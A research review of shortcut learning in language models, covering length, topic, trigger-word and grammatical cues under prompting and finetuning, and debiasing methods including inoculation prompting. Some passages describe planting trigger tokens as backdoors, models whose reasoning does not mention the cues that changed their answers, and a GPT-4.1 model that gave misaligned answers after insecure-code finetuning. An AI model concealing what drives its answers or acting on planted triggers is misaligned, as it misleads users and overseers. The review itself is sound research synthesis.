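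Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested language-only models and found that reasoning and non-reasoning models were about equally susceptible to cues in the examples. One cue was that the correct answer always came first. This pattern rarely appeared in the models' reasoning, even when their answers followed it. Length is similarly hard to justify as a reason for an answer, so it probably wouldn't appear in the reasoning of a model that relied on it either.

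*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models also rely on accidental links in their training data between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area. They lose accuracy when a familiar pattern appears in a different area. The researchers consider their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset containing those links. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

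## Topics, trigger words and ambiguous examples as sources of bias

Length has little to do with what a text means, so other accidental patterns might be easier or harder for models to pick up than length. Researchers have planted biases based on topic, inserted words and grammar, and models have learned all of these. The strength of the bias depends heavily on the feature and on how well the model can do the real task.

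### A topic tied to one label

Zhou and colleagues tied what a review mentions to whether it is favourable. If every example that mentions food is favourable, a model may call a bad review favourable because it mentions "Thai steak", even if no example contained those words. Their reviews covered shoes (Amazon), films (IMDB), local businesses (Yelp) and restaurants (CeBaB), with three subjects, or "concepts", for each. They also used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

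Human annotators had already marked the concepts in CeBaB, and Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT to mark them in the other datasets. On CeBaB's "service" concept, ChatGPT matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among five human annotators.

To make a biased training set, the researchers deleted the texts that mention the concept and have the less common label. For food in CeBaB, where ratings run from 0 to 4 and 3 and 4 count as favourable, they deleted the unfavourable reviews that mention food. They then finetuned one model on the biased set and another on the original data.

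Each prompt had eight demonstrations. In the biased prompt for food, four favourable reviews mentioned food and four unfavourable ones didn't. The balanced prompt also had four favourable and four unfavourable reviews, but the labels were evenly split both among reviews that mentioned food and among those that didn't. Zhou and colleagues averaged the results over three selections of demonstrations.

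The table shows the bias score, in percentage points, before and after planting the bias. The first two models were finetuned (Llama 2 with LoRA), and GPT-3.5 was prompted. The average shift is the mean change toward the planted bias across all 12 review concepts.

| | DistilBERT | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeBaB, food | −0.71 → 14.94 | 3.04 → 3.67 | 0.66 → 3.24 |
| CeBaB, ambiance | −0.90 → 7.02 | 0.41 → 1.35 | 2.58 → 2.21 |
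| Amazon, colour | 1.38 → 14.99 | 3.87 → 7.93 | 9.46 → 10.99 |
| BoolQ, history | 5.21 → 50.63 | 0.82 → 2.73 | −3.88 → −3.93 |
| Average shift, reviews | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. On reviews that mention the concept, average accuracy fell from 79.38% to 74.31% for DistilBERT and from 76.80% to 76.42% for GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few demonstrations are not enough to form a strong shortcut.

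These results do not show that prompting is safer than finetuning. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, far smaller than GPT-3.5. It was also finetuned on thousands of examples (CeBaB has 7,350 before any deletions), while GPT-3.5's prompt contained eight.

The Llama 2 results in Zhou and colleagues' appendix suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice between prompting and finetuning. Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters, was finetuned on the same biased datasets as DistilBERT, but its average shift was less than a third as large and not much above GPT-3.5's. A comparison of prompting with finetuning that used only DistilBERT would have greatly exaggerated the difference.

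DistilBERT's bias score shifted most on BoolQ, the task it was worst at. It answered only about 60% of the questions correctly even with the original training data, and planting a link between history and "yes" moved its bias score by 45 points. A model that can't do a task has little to rely on except a shortcut like this one. Llama 2 was about 80% accurate, and its score moved by 2 points.

Shortcuts probably don't explain all of the loss in accuracy. When Llama 2 was trained on the biased food data, its accuracy fell by 10 points on reviews that mention food and by 12 on those that don't, while its bias score barely moved. Deleting reviews to create the bias leaves less training data and a higher share of favourable ratings, which can hurt accuracy on all reviews. Deleting the same number of reviews at random would have measured the effect of the smaller dataset, but Zhou and colleagues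 compared the biased set only with the full original data.

The shifts measured with prompting are also close in size to the sampling error. Even if CeBaB's 2,000 test reviews were evenly spread over the five ratings, with and without the concept, a bias score would have a standard error of about 3 points at 60% accuracy. Some of this noise cancels because both prompts are tested on the same reviews, but a shift of 2.6 points for food is weak evidence by itself. GPT-3.5's score moved in the planted direction for 9 of the 12 review concepts. If either direction were equally likely, at least 9 would do so 7% of the time. (The paper's text and table differ on which service reviews were unfavourable in the prompts, and this count follows the table.) For each finetuned model, 11 of the 12 scores moved in the planted direction.

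The bias in the prompts also differed from the bias in the finetuning data. In the biased prompt, reviews that don't mention food are always unfavourable, so the presence of the concept (food) predicts the label perfectly. The finetuning sets apparently included both labels for reviews without the concept, which makes the cue weaker.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the stronger kind of bias for finetuning. They trained Llama 3 8B on CeBaB reviews in which every review that mentions ambiance has a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review has 0, 1 or 2. When tested on reviews with the opposite link, it was less accurate than a model trained without the link, so newer models of this size can still learn a concept shortcut. But each review came with a list of the concepts it mentions, which makes the shortcut easier to learn than from the text alone.

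*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the same two-sided filter for ambiance, with 4,038 training reviews that fit the rule "ambiance means favourable" and 4,279 test reviews that break it. If these make up the whole collection, the rule is right for only 49% of the unfiltered reviews, so the experimenters' filtering created almost all of the link between ambiance and favourable reviews.

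### Trigger words

Selecting examples by topic or length also selects for anything correlated with that feature. Inserting a cue into existing examples avoids this problem. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) did this with words, symbols, sentences and writing styles, which they call triggers.

In the main experiments, the researchers gave the model four demonstrations. They chose a target label, such as "positive", and added a trigger to the end of each demonstration with that label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test inputs with the other label. A model that relies on the trigger instead of the rest of the text will wrongly give these inputs the target label.

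The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for four OPT models. The averages cover two sets of film reviews, a set of product reviews and a set of social media posts that may be offensive.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy before | SST-2 fall, word | SST-2 fall, sentence | Average fall, word | Average fall, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
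| OPT-6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Accuracy fell this much only when the trigger was in both the demonstrations and the test inputs. Adding it only to the demonstrations changed accuracy by at most 6.4 points, and adding it only to the test inputs changed it by less than 4. The models must therefore have picked up the link between trigger and label from the prompt.

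Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. The average drop in accuracy from the word trigger doubled between OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B, but it did not rise steadily across the smaller models. The average drop from the sentence trigger was almost the same at every size. On the product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered the largest OPT model's accuracy by 35 points, compared with 49 to 59 for the others.

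The GPT-2 results are weaker evidence for an effect of size than they appear. The word trigger lowered the large version's score by 33.7 points on average and the base version's by only 1.0. But the base version scored between 50% and 53% even without a trigger, so it was close to guessing and had learned little of anything from its demonstrations.

The trend reversed in a second task, in which the model had to copy a film director's name out of a sentence. Tang and colleagues marked the director's name with a trigger in the demonstrations, then put the trigger around an actor's name in the test sentence. When the trigger was a word, accuracy fell by 15.6 points for OPT-1.3B and 6.6 for OPT-13B. Schoch and Ji also found no consistent effect of size on length bias in OPT models, so the claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts has weak support within this family.

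More demonstrations made the trigger less harmful. Among prompts with two, four, six or eight demonstrations, the trigger did the most damage with two in three of the four OPT models, and with four in OPT-13B. In Schoch and Ji's experiments, however, length bias tended to grow with more demonstrations. This may be because a repeated sentence is easy to detect after one or two examples, so further demonstrations mainly help the model learn the real task, while a length pattern is hard to detect until there are several texts to compare.

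In a prompt with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell more when only one contained the trigger than when four did. Triggers at the end of the text lowered accuracy the most, and triggers at random positions lowered it the least. Choosing demonstrations that gave high accuracy on ordinary inputs did not help.

A difference in style is more likely to occur by accident than an odd sentence at the end of a review, so Tang and colleagues also rewrote the target label's demonstrations in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible. Accuracy on misleading test inputs fell noticeably.

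Finetuned models are also vulnerable to small triggers. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted tokens linked to a label into the training texts for LoRA. In one of their tests, on 25,000 texts, the original model put 56% in class 0. After training with a single date token linked to class 0, the model put 98.7% there. After training with the token linked to class 1 instead, it put 98.0% in class 1. The test texts presumably all contained the token.

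*LoRA Users Beware* reports that the LoRA set-ups that use the fewest resources are the most vulnerable to aggressive attacks. This seems to conflict with the backdoor experiments in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, where LoRA was less resistant at higher ranks. The effect of rank may depend on how strong the planted cue is, so a comparison with prompting should test LoRA at more than one rank.

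Researchers still use planted cues in prompts to test newer models. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) includes a version of the black-square test in which the square in the test question always marks a wrong answer. In Chua and Evans' experiments with this cue, the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned the square in 3% of the cases where the square changed its answer, far less often than the reasoning models did.

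Scoring errors can distort the results of these tests. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama models often answered all the example questions before the test question, so a program that reads only the first line scores the answer to the wrong question. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma model's average over the held-out cues from 0.596 to 0.546, a large enough change to matter when comparing two methods.

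### Demonstrations that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) examines which rule a model tends to follow when its demonstrations fit the task and a shortcut equally well.

In one prompt, all the examples labelled 1 are favourable film reviews and all those labelled 0 are unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either the opinion or the subject. Testing the model on a favourable restaurant review shows which one it uses, because it will answer 1 if it follows the opinion and 0 if it follows the subject.

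More generally, let h₁ be the feature that defines the usual task and h₂ an alternative. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, on which h₁ and h₂ agree. The 1,200 test items were ones on which they disagree. The measure for each feature h is

h-accuracy = share of test items on which the model's answer matches h

The two values always add up to 100%, so 50% means no preference. The labels were 0 and 1, which don't indicate the task. Si and colleagues shuffled the demonstrations and corrected for any general leaning towards one label.

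The experiments tested two versions of GPT-3, the original Davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. In the review task, both models were strongly biased towards using the opinion expressed over almost every alternative feature, including length, final punctuation and whether the text contained the word "food". Neither had a clear bias between a comment's toxicity and features such as the religion or gender it mentioned.

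Davinci and text-davinci-002 differed on tasks with pairs of texts. On MNLI, which Si and colleagues reduced to two labels, Davinci often followed the alternative feature, while text-davinci-002 usually followed entailment. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the alternative. The last column gives the highest percentage for text-davinci-002 after Si and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage the alternative rule.

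| Alternative feature | Davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002, most effective change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 | 95.5 (label words) |
| Government text or phone call | 89.1 | 39.5 | 97.7 (label words) |
| Word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 | 51.9 (clearer examples) |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 | 63.4 (instruction) |
| Hypothesis longer or shorter than premise | 52.3 | 27.3 | 53.8 (explanations) |

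Si and colleagues tried four changes: replacing 0 and 1 with meaningful label words, adding an instruction that named the rule, adding a short explanation after each demonstration, and replacing half of the demonstrations with examples on which the two features disagree. Averaged over all tasks, explanations moved text-davinci-002 furthest towards the alternative features, raising the match from 30.5% to 64.3%. Replacing demonstrations raised it to 51.6%, slightly less than instructions or label words did. Instructions had little effect on davinci, and replacing demonstrations worked best for it.

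The changes worked well when a model already preferred the intended feature or had no strong preference, but less well when it preferred a different feature. For length, even with the best change, text-davinci-002 stayed close to 50%, about as likely to follow entailment as the length rule it had been told to use.

Si and colleagues' result may be compatible with Schoch and Ji's evidence that models pick up length bias from 16 demonstrations. A model can follow the task on most inputs and still rely on length when it is uncertain. Its predictions would then mostly follow the task in Si and colleagues' test, but it would lose accuracy on inputs whose length is misleading. The two studies also used different models and defined length differently, with Schoch and Ji counting the words in the whole input.

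The preference test can't measure a partial lean of this kind without a baseline. On a two-label task, every wrong answer to an item where the two features disagree matches the alternative feature, so the 27.3% for length could come from reliance on length, ordinary mistakes, or both. Running the same test items after demonstrations in which length varies independently of the label would show how many of these answers are mistakes.

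Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, report less favourable results for instruction-trained models. They tested ChatGPT on 1,000 HANS items. Without demonstrations, it was 26 points less accurate when the correct answer was "not entailed" than when it was "entailed". With 16 random demonstrations, the gap was still 16 points. Such models may therefore still use word overlap, even though Si and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 generally prefers entailment. In Si and colleagues' own test, 39% of that model's answers matched the overlap rule.

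Sun and colleagues also found that label words can lead a model to use a shortcut. In separate runs, also with 16 demonstrations, the gap was 23 points when the prompt described the task and used the labels "Yes" and "No". It fell to 1.6 points when the prompt left out the description and used arbitrary labels such as "A4" and "B6". But accuracy also fell, from 72.4% to 65.6%, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the prompt made the task less clear. With 64 demonstrations, accuracy was about 76% with either prompt, but the gap was 25 points with the task description and 0.5 without it.

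The newer comparison of ambiguous and clear demonstrations in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* provides less evidence about which rule a model prefers. It drew from only ten examples of each kind in two tasks, and it measured accuracy on the intended task instead of testing a specific alternative rule.

### Grammatical patterns in finetuning data

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* tested a subtler cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" follows a pattern of adverb, verb, proper noun and participle. If most questions with this pattern in the training data are about geography, the pattern may determine what kind of answer a model gives. In one example, a model answered the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France."

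To plant the link, the researchers took pairs of related names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They gave each relation its own grammatical pattern and kept the wording neutral so that only the grammar would identify the relation. For example, Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They finetuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such examples.

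They then asked the models to complete the pairs in the original sentences, in reworded versions, and in sentences with a pattern from another relation. The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruction-trained models.

| Test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same grammar, opposite meaning | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
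| Grammar from another relation | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Reversing the sentence's meaning while keeping its grammar hardly changed accuracy, but using another relation's grammar cut accuracy roughly in half. Larger models were no more robust to this change in grammar.

The 13B model gives the clearest evidence of a link between grammar and subject. Ordinary paraphrases harmed the 1B model's performance almost as much as borrowed grammar did, so it may simply have memorised its training sentences. The 13B model handled paraphrases well but failed with borrowed grammar. Training a second model on the same sentences, with the patterns spread randomly over the relations, would provide the equivalent of a random-sampling baseline and show how much of the failure comes from the planted link.

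The evidence from models trained on ordinary data is weaker. For these models, the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it didn't, then replaced words with synonyms and tested both groups again. On posts labelled by sentiment, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.69 with familiar patterns and 0.36 with unfamiliar ones. But a model that fails on a sentence will probably fail on a near copy of it, whatever the reason, so this method would produce a gap even if the model had never linked grammar to subject.

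## Removing a learned bias with examples in the prompt or in the training data

A finetuned model can still learn from demonstrations, so a prompt might correct a shortcut that finetuning taught. Schoch and Ji tested this on the models they had finetuned with 200 length-biased examples, putting 16 demonstrations before each test input. Some prompts had random demonstrations. Others had demonstrations from the opposite tails of the length distribution, so the prompt for a model finetuned on short True and long False examples contained long True and short False ones.

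Random demonstrations counteracted the length bias. Demonstrations from the opposite tails reversed it, because the model followed the length pattern in the prompt rather than the contrary one it had learned in finetuning. Schoch and Ji discuss these results for Llama 3 on HANS, PAWS-X and WNLI, and add charts for GPT-Neo and the other datasets. They give no numbers, so it is unclear how much bias remained after random demonstrations.

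The biases from finetuning and from the prompt evidently do not simply add together. Suppose finetuning gives a model a bias score of 0.50 and reversed demonstrations change the score by −0.50 (invented numbers). If the effects were additive, reversed demonstrations would bring the score to zero, and random ones, which favor neither direction on average, would leave it at 0.50. A stronger effect from the prompt could explain why the reversed demonstrations overshot zero, but not why the random ones reduced the bias.

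Schoch and Ji call this unlearning, but only the prompt has changed, so the user has to include the demonstrations with every test input. The finetuning is still worth having only if the finetuned model does better than the original model when both get the same random demonstrations. Schoch and Ji ran both models this way but do not compare the results.

### Did the demonstrations override the shortcut?

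Schoch and Ji suggest that the model may know the task from pretraining and that demonstrations bring out this knowledge. They leave open whether this knowledge overrides what the model learned during finetuning.

Another possibility, which they do not test, is that the longer prompt differs too much from the finetuning data to trigger the shortcut, whatever the demonstrations contain. The models presumably saw one example at a time during finetuning, and in HANS those examples had about 13 or 27 words. A HANS test input with 16 random demonstrations in front of it has about 350 words.

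If demonstrations override the shortcut, they should still do so when the finetuning data also contains long prompts. If the shortcut is only inactive, it could return in any prompt that more closely resembles the finetuning format.

Two further prompts would help distinguish these explanations. One replaces the demonstrations with neutral filler of the same length, such as unlabelled encyclopedia text. The other uses demonstrations with the same length pattern as the finetuning data. The table shows the bias expected in the finetuned model under each explanation.

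| Text before the test input | Demonstrations override the shortcut | Longer prompt fails to trigger the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | Little bias | Little bias |
| Demonstrations with reversed lengths | Reverse bias | Reverse bias |
| Neutral filler | Full finetuned bias | Little bias |
| Demonstrations with the finetuned length pattern | More bias than the original model has with this prompt | Same bias as the original model has with this prompt |

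The results so far fit both explanations. Testing with filler would distinguish them more clearly than testing with demonstrations of the finetuned pattern, because those demonstrations teach the bias to any model, which might make the extra bias from finetuning hard to detect. But filler can disturb a model's answers for other reasons, so an experimenter would need to try several kinds.

### Rebalancing the training data

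Changing the training data addresses the bias before the model learns it. Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of changing the data to counter topic shortcuts, such as the link between mentions of music and favourable film reviews.

- **Downsampling** deletes texts that mention the concept and have the more common label, until the labels are balanced.
- **Counterfactual upsampling** adds texts instead. ChatGPT takes a review with the rarer label and writes the concept into it while keeping the opinion the same. For example, it added "The food options consisted of a small cafe with limited choices" to a complaint about a zoo.
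- **Masking** hides the ten words most strongly associated with the concept. For a word t and a concept c, the strength of association is log[p(t, c) / (p(t)p(c))], which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. For colour in shoe reviews, the words included "teal", "maroon" and "champagne".

The table shows the average absolute bias score, in percentage points, across the review concepts on which Zhou and colleagues tested these methods. They report the first three DistilBERT averages, and the rest are calculated from their results for each concept.

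| Training data | DistilBERT, 8 concepts | Llama 2, 10 concepts | DistilBERT accuracy on texts with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 4.19 | 79.2% |
| Downsampled | 3.43 | 3.91 | 79.4% |
| Counterfactuals added | 2.74 | 2.90 | 80.4% |
| Words masked | 4.41 | 2.98 | 79.6% |

Counterfactual upsampling did best for both models, but its advantage is less secure than the averages suggest. Nearly half of DistilBERT's improvement came from one concept, music, where the score fell from 12.07 to 4.05. In Llama 2, upsampling worsened the music score, raising it from 5.35 to 8.01. Masking did almost as well as upsampling in Llama 2, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that a concept shortcut involves more than a few words.

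Some of the remaining bias may not come from the training data. For mentions of style in shoe reviews, upsampling lowered the score only from 11.56 to 9.16 in DistilBERT and from 16.01 to 11.37 in Llama 2. GPT-3.5, which was not finetuned on these reviews, scored 11.58 with balanced demonstrations. Perhaps favourable reviews that mention style are easier to classify than unfavourable ones, a difference that rebalancing the training data can't remove. Zhou and colleagues note that balanced prompts do not fully eliminate the bias either.

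These experiments started from the original datasets rather than the versions with a planted bias, which matters for downsampling. If every review that mentions food is favourable, downsampling can equalise the labels only by deleting all of those reviews. Upsampling could still work, because it creates the missing unfavourable examples.

The zoo complaint also shows how upsampling could introduce a new bias, because the inserted sentence adds 11 words. If ChatGPT mainly lengthens unfavourable reviews this way, the unfavourable reviews that mention food will tend to be longer, and a model might learn length instead of the topic. An experimenter could check for this by comparing average review lengths before training.

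For length, downsampling would mean deleting examples until the texts under each label have similar lengths, and upsampling would mean using a language model to lengthen or shorten texts without changing their labels. Masking has no direct equivalent because no particular words make a text long.

### Gender bias in prompted and finetuned models

Removing a bias that comes from pretraining is a different problem, because no set of task examples caused it. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) compared examples in the prompt with finetuning as ways to remove gender bias in English, in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*.

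They first asked whether a pretrained model's bias predicts its bias after it adapts to a task. Three tests measured the original bias by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences such as "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". Three others measured bias in question answering, inference, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The models adapted to these tasks through either finetuning or 16 random demonstrations.

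Across eight models, the correlation between bias before and after adaptation was higher with in-context learning (0.29 to 0.44) than with finetuning (−0.02 to 0.25) in all nine comparisons. With only eight models, however, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero, so none of these correlations is significant. The nine comparisons also used the same eight models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine separate experiments would be.

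Kaneko and colleagues then compared two finetuning methods and two prompting methods for reducing the bias. One finetuning method trained the model on text with the gender words swapped, so "She is a nurse" became "He is a nurse". The other adjusted the model's internal representations to separate gender from occupation. One prompting method instructed the model to avoid stereotypes, and the other gave it examples that contradict them.

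A method that removes more bias may also lower task performance more, so the researchers matched the methods on bias before comparing their performance. During debiasing, they picked a version of the finetuned model whose bias score was within 0.005 of the prompted model's. At that level of bias, finetuning lowered performance on the three tasks more than prompting did. They show the losses only in a chart.

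Kaneko and colleagues also measured how much each method changed the model's final internal state for the same inputs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. The similarity to the original model was 0.51–0.66 after finetuning and 0.73–0.87 with prompting. They take this as a sign that prompting preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining.

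All eight models have between 61 million and 256 million parameters, and models of this size usually learn little from demonstrations. A model that barely responds to its prompt would keep its original bias and internal states, which would produce the same pattern. The study gives some reason to try a prompt before retraining, but it does not establish that prompting would have fewer side effects than retraining in a model with billions of parameters. It also concerns a bias that the models already had, whereas the length experiment used demonstrations to counter a bias that came from finetuning.

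### Training part of the prompt

Guo and colleagues, who found large gender gaps between random draws of demonstrations, developed a remedy called ReBE that combines prompting with training. It puts a few trainable vectors in front of the prompt, where the model processes them like words. Training adjusts these vectors but not the model's weights. With ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, training would change 40,960 numbers.

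Training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

α × L_acc + (1 − α) × L_bias

L_acc is the ordinary loss for predicting the right emotion. L_bias compares the model's internal representations of sentences. For a sentence i, let j be a sentence with the same emotion but a different gender, and let k range over the sentences with the same gender but a different emotion. The loss for that pair is

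−log[exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ/τ)]

where z is the representation of a sentence and τ is a constant. The loss is low when "He feels happy" is close to "She feels happy" and far from "He feels sad". Minimising it should make the representation depend on emotion instead of gender.

Guo and colleagues trained the vectors on 400 sentences. The table shows their results for OPT-6.7B, in percent or percentage points. The recall gap is the largest difference between genders, across all emotions, in how often the model recognises an emotion. The error gap is the largest difference between genders in how often it mistakes one particular emotion for another. DPP is a method for selecting relevant and varied demonstrations.

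| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Recall gap, average | Recall gap, worst draw | Error gap, average | Error gap, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81 | 18 | 46.8 | 20 | 46.5 |
| Gender-balanced | 80 | 17 | 33.3 | 21 | 41.7 |
| Counterfactual | 77 | 15 | 36.9 | 15 | 36.9 |
| Random with ReBE | 78 | 15 | 32.2 | 19 | 44.7 |
| DPP | 87 | 14 | 27.3 | 14 | 27.3 |
| DPP with ReBE | 87 | 12 | 25.0 | 12 | 24.7 |

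With random demonstrations, ReBE cut the worst recall gap by almost 15 points. Balancing the genders in the prompt cut it nearly as much without any training, and counterfactual demonstrations did better on the error gap. Combining DPP and ReBE gave the smallest gaps, but most of the improvement came from DPP. Choosing better demonstrations therefore seems to matter more here than training the extra vectors.

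A test on GPT-J-6B shows why the method needs both losses. With L_bias alone, the average recall gap fell from 15 points to 2, but accuracy fell from 84% to 26%, about what random guessing among four emotions would give. A model that can't recognise emotions does about equally badly for men and women, so the gap between them is small. With both losses, accuracy stayed at 84% and the worst recall gap fell from 29.5 points to 22.1, although the average gap hardly changed.

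### Training a model to resist biased demonstrations

The methods so far correct a particular model or dataset. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model that learns from biased examples without picking up the bias. They trained an 80-million-parameter network from scratch instead of using a pretrained language model. Each of the millions of training sequences consisted of labelled examples followed by a query.

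The main dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Training on ordinary sequences failed because every sequence posed the same task. The network memorised the task in its weights and ignored the examples, so it did no better with 512 examples than with four on the group of pictures it classified least accurately.

The researchers converted each picture into a list of numbers and shuffled the positions in this list differently for each sequence, so the network had to work out the task from the examples. They also kept the link between bird and background in the examples but removed it from the queries. A network that relied on the background would get many queries wrong during training and have a higher loss.

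The next table shows percent accuracy on the weakest of the four combinations of label and spurious feature, with 512 examples. For "Waterbirds-severe", the researchers added a strong background signal to the numerical representations of the pictures. The MultiNLI task is to separate contradictions from other sentence pairs, and the spurious feature is negation words. The last two rows show classifiers trained on the same 512 examples, one in the ordinary way and one with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group.

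| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequences | 84.8 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Shuffling only | 92.6 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Shuffling and balanced queries | 92.0 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 88.5 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.1 | 86.9 | 87.2 |

Balanced queries made a large difference only when the spurious feature was strong. On MultiNLI, the one language task, all methods except training on ordinary sequences scored within about half a point of each other. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose the settings for every method by test accuracy, which makes these small differences even less informative.

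The network also learned to ignore one feature rather than spurious features in general. After training on Waterbirds, it classified every Waterbirds-severe picture correctly when the bird matched the background and incorrectly when it did not. The researchers then trained a network on many artificial tasks with different spurious features. It did well on new animal categories and on Waterbirds, but its accuracy was close to zero on its worst group in Waterbirds-severe.

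To apply the same method to length, one could finetune a language model on many prompts in which length differs between labels in the demonstrations but not in the test inputs. The Waterbirds results suggest that such a model would learn to ignore length but might still base its predictions on a topic or a trigger word.

### Inoculation prompting

Wichers and colleagues state the shortcut in the training prompt, a method they call **inoculation prompting**. For the restaurant reviews in which ambiance always went with a high rating, they added an instruction such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They left the examples and labels unchanged and removed the instruction at test time. They hypothesize that a model trained to use the shortcut on request will not learn to use it without a request.

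On reviews with the link reversed, the best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and even the worst did substantially better than ordinary finetuning. Instructions about food or shoe size worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and testing does not alone explain the effect. The method also worked for a link between food and ratings when the reviews came without a list of the concepts they mention.

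Wichers and colleagues finetuned the model normally and told it at test time that any review could have any rating, regardless of category. This made only a small difference, but in the length experiment, 16 random demonstrations did counteract the bias of a finetuned Llama 3 8B. Demonstrations may correct a shortcut better than an instruction does. However, a short instruction also keeps the prompt much closer to the finetuning format than 16 demonstrations do, so the change in format could instead explain the length result.

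The inoculation prompts that worked best were those that made the original model use the shortcut most. In the review experiment, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the shortcut and how well it worked was 0.90. Length could therefore be hard to inoculate against, since no prompt that Si, Friedman and colleagues tried made text-davinci-002 clearly prefer a length rule to the task. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with harmful behaviour, which inoculation prompts often failed to bring out before finetuning, possibly because the model refused.

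Inoculation does not erase the shortcut. When Wichers and colleagues put the ambiance instruction back at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a normally finetuned one did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that an unwanted behaviour can also return without an instruction that asks for it. The researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using an instruction to be a malicious assistant as the inoculation. The model later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under several other instructions, some of them harmless.

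*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, the behaviour came back under prompts that produced internal states similar to those during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.

The same measurement could help explain the length result. An experimenter could compare a finetuned model's internal states during finetuning with its states when the prompt contains random demonstrations or filler. If the length bias weakens as the states become less similar, regardless of what the prompt contains, then the model probably still has the shortcut and the prompt just fails to trigger it.

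### What the user must know about the bias

Most of these methods work only for someone who already suspects a particular feature.

| Method | Knowledge about the bias | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | None, but their source must be free of the bias | None |
| Downsampling | Which feature is spurious | The feature, for every training example |
| Counterfactual upsampling | Which feature, and how to add it without changing the label | The feature, for every training example |
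| Masking | Which feature, and which words express it | The feature, to find those words |
| Swapping gender words | That gender is the problem, and which words mark it | None |
| Instruction against stereotypes | That stereotypes are the problem | None |
| ReBE | Which feature is spurious | The feature, for each of the 400 training sentences |
| Balanced queries | Which feature is spurious in the training tasks | The feature, for every training example |
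| Inoculation prompting | Which feature, which label it favours, and how to describe this | None |

Labeling examples by length takes almost no work, because a program can count the words in each one. Zhou and colleagues could use ChatGPT to label topics. Artificial tasks make labeling easier for Harutyunyan and colleagues, since whoever creates a spurious feature knows which examples have it. Thinking of the right feature before training is harder than labeling it.

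Random demonstrations are the only method in the table that could correct a bias nobody has noticed, but the length experiment gave them an advantage that most users would lack. Schoch and Ji planted the bias themselves, so they could draw the random demonstrations from data largely free of it. A user who hasn't noticed a bias in the finetuning data would probably draw the demonstrations from the same biased data.

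## Where the shortcut comes from

A model that relies on length after seeing length-biased examples may already have favoured length after pretraining, or it may have learned the correlation between length and label from the examples. The learning procedure may also favour some patterns over others, so that the same examples produce a stronger shortcut through finetuning than through in-context learning, or the reverse.

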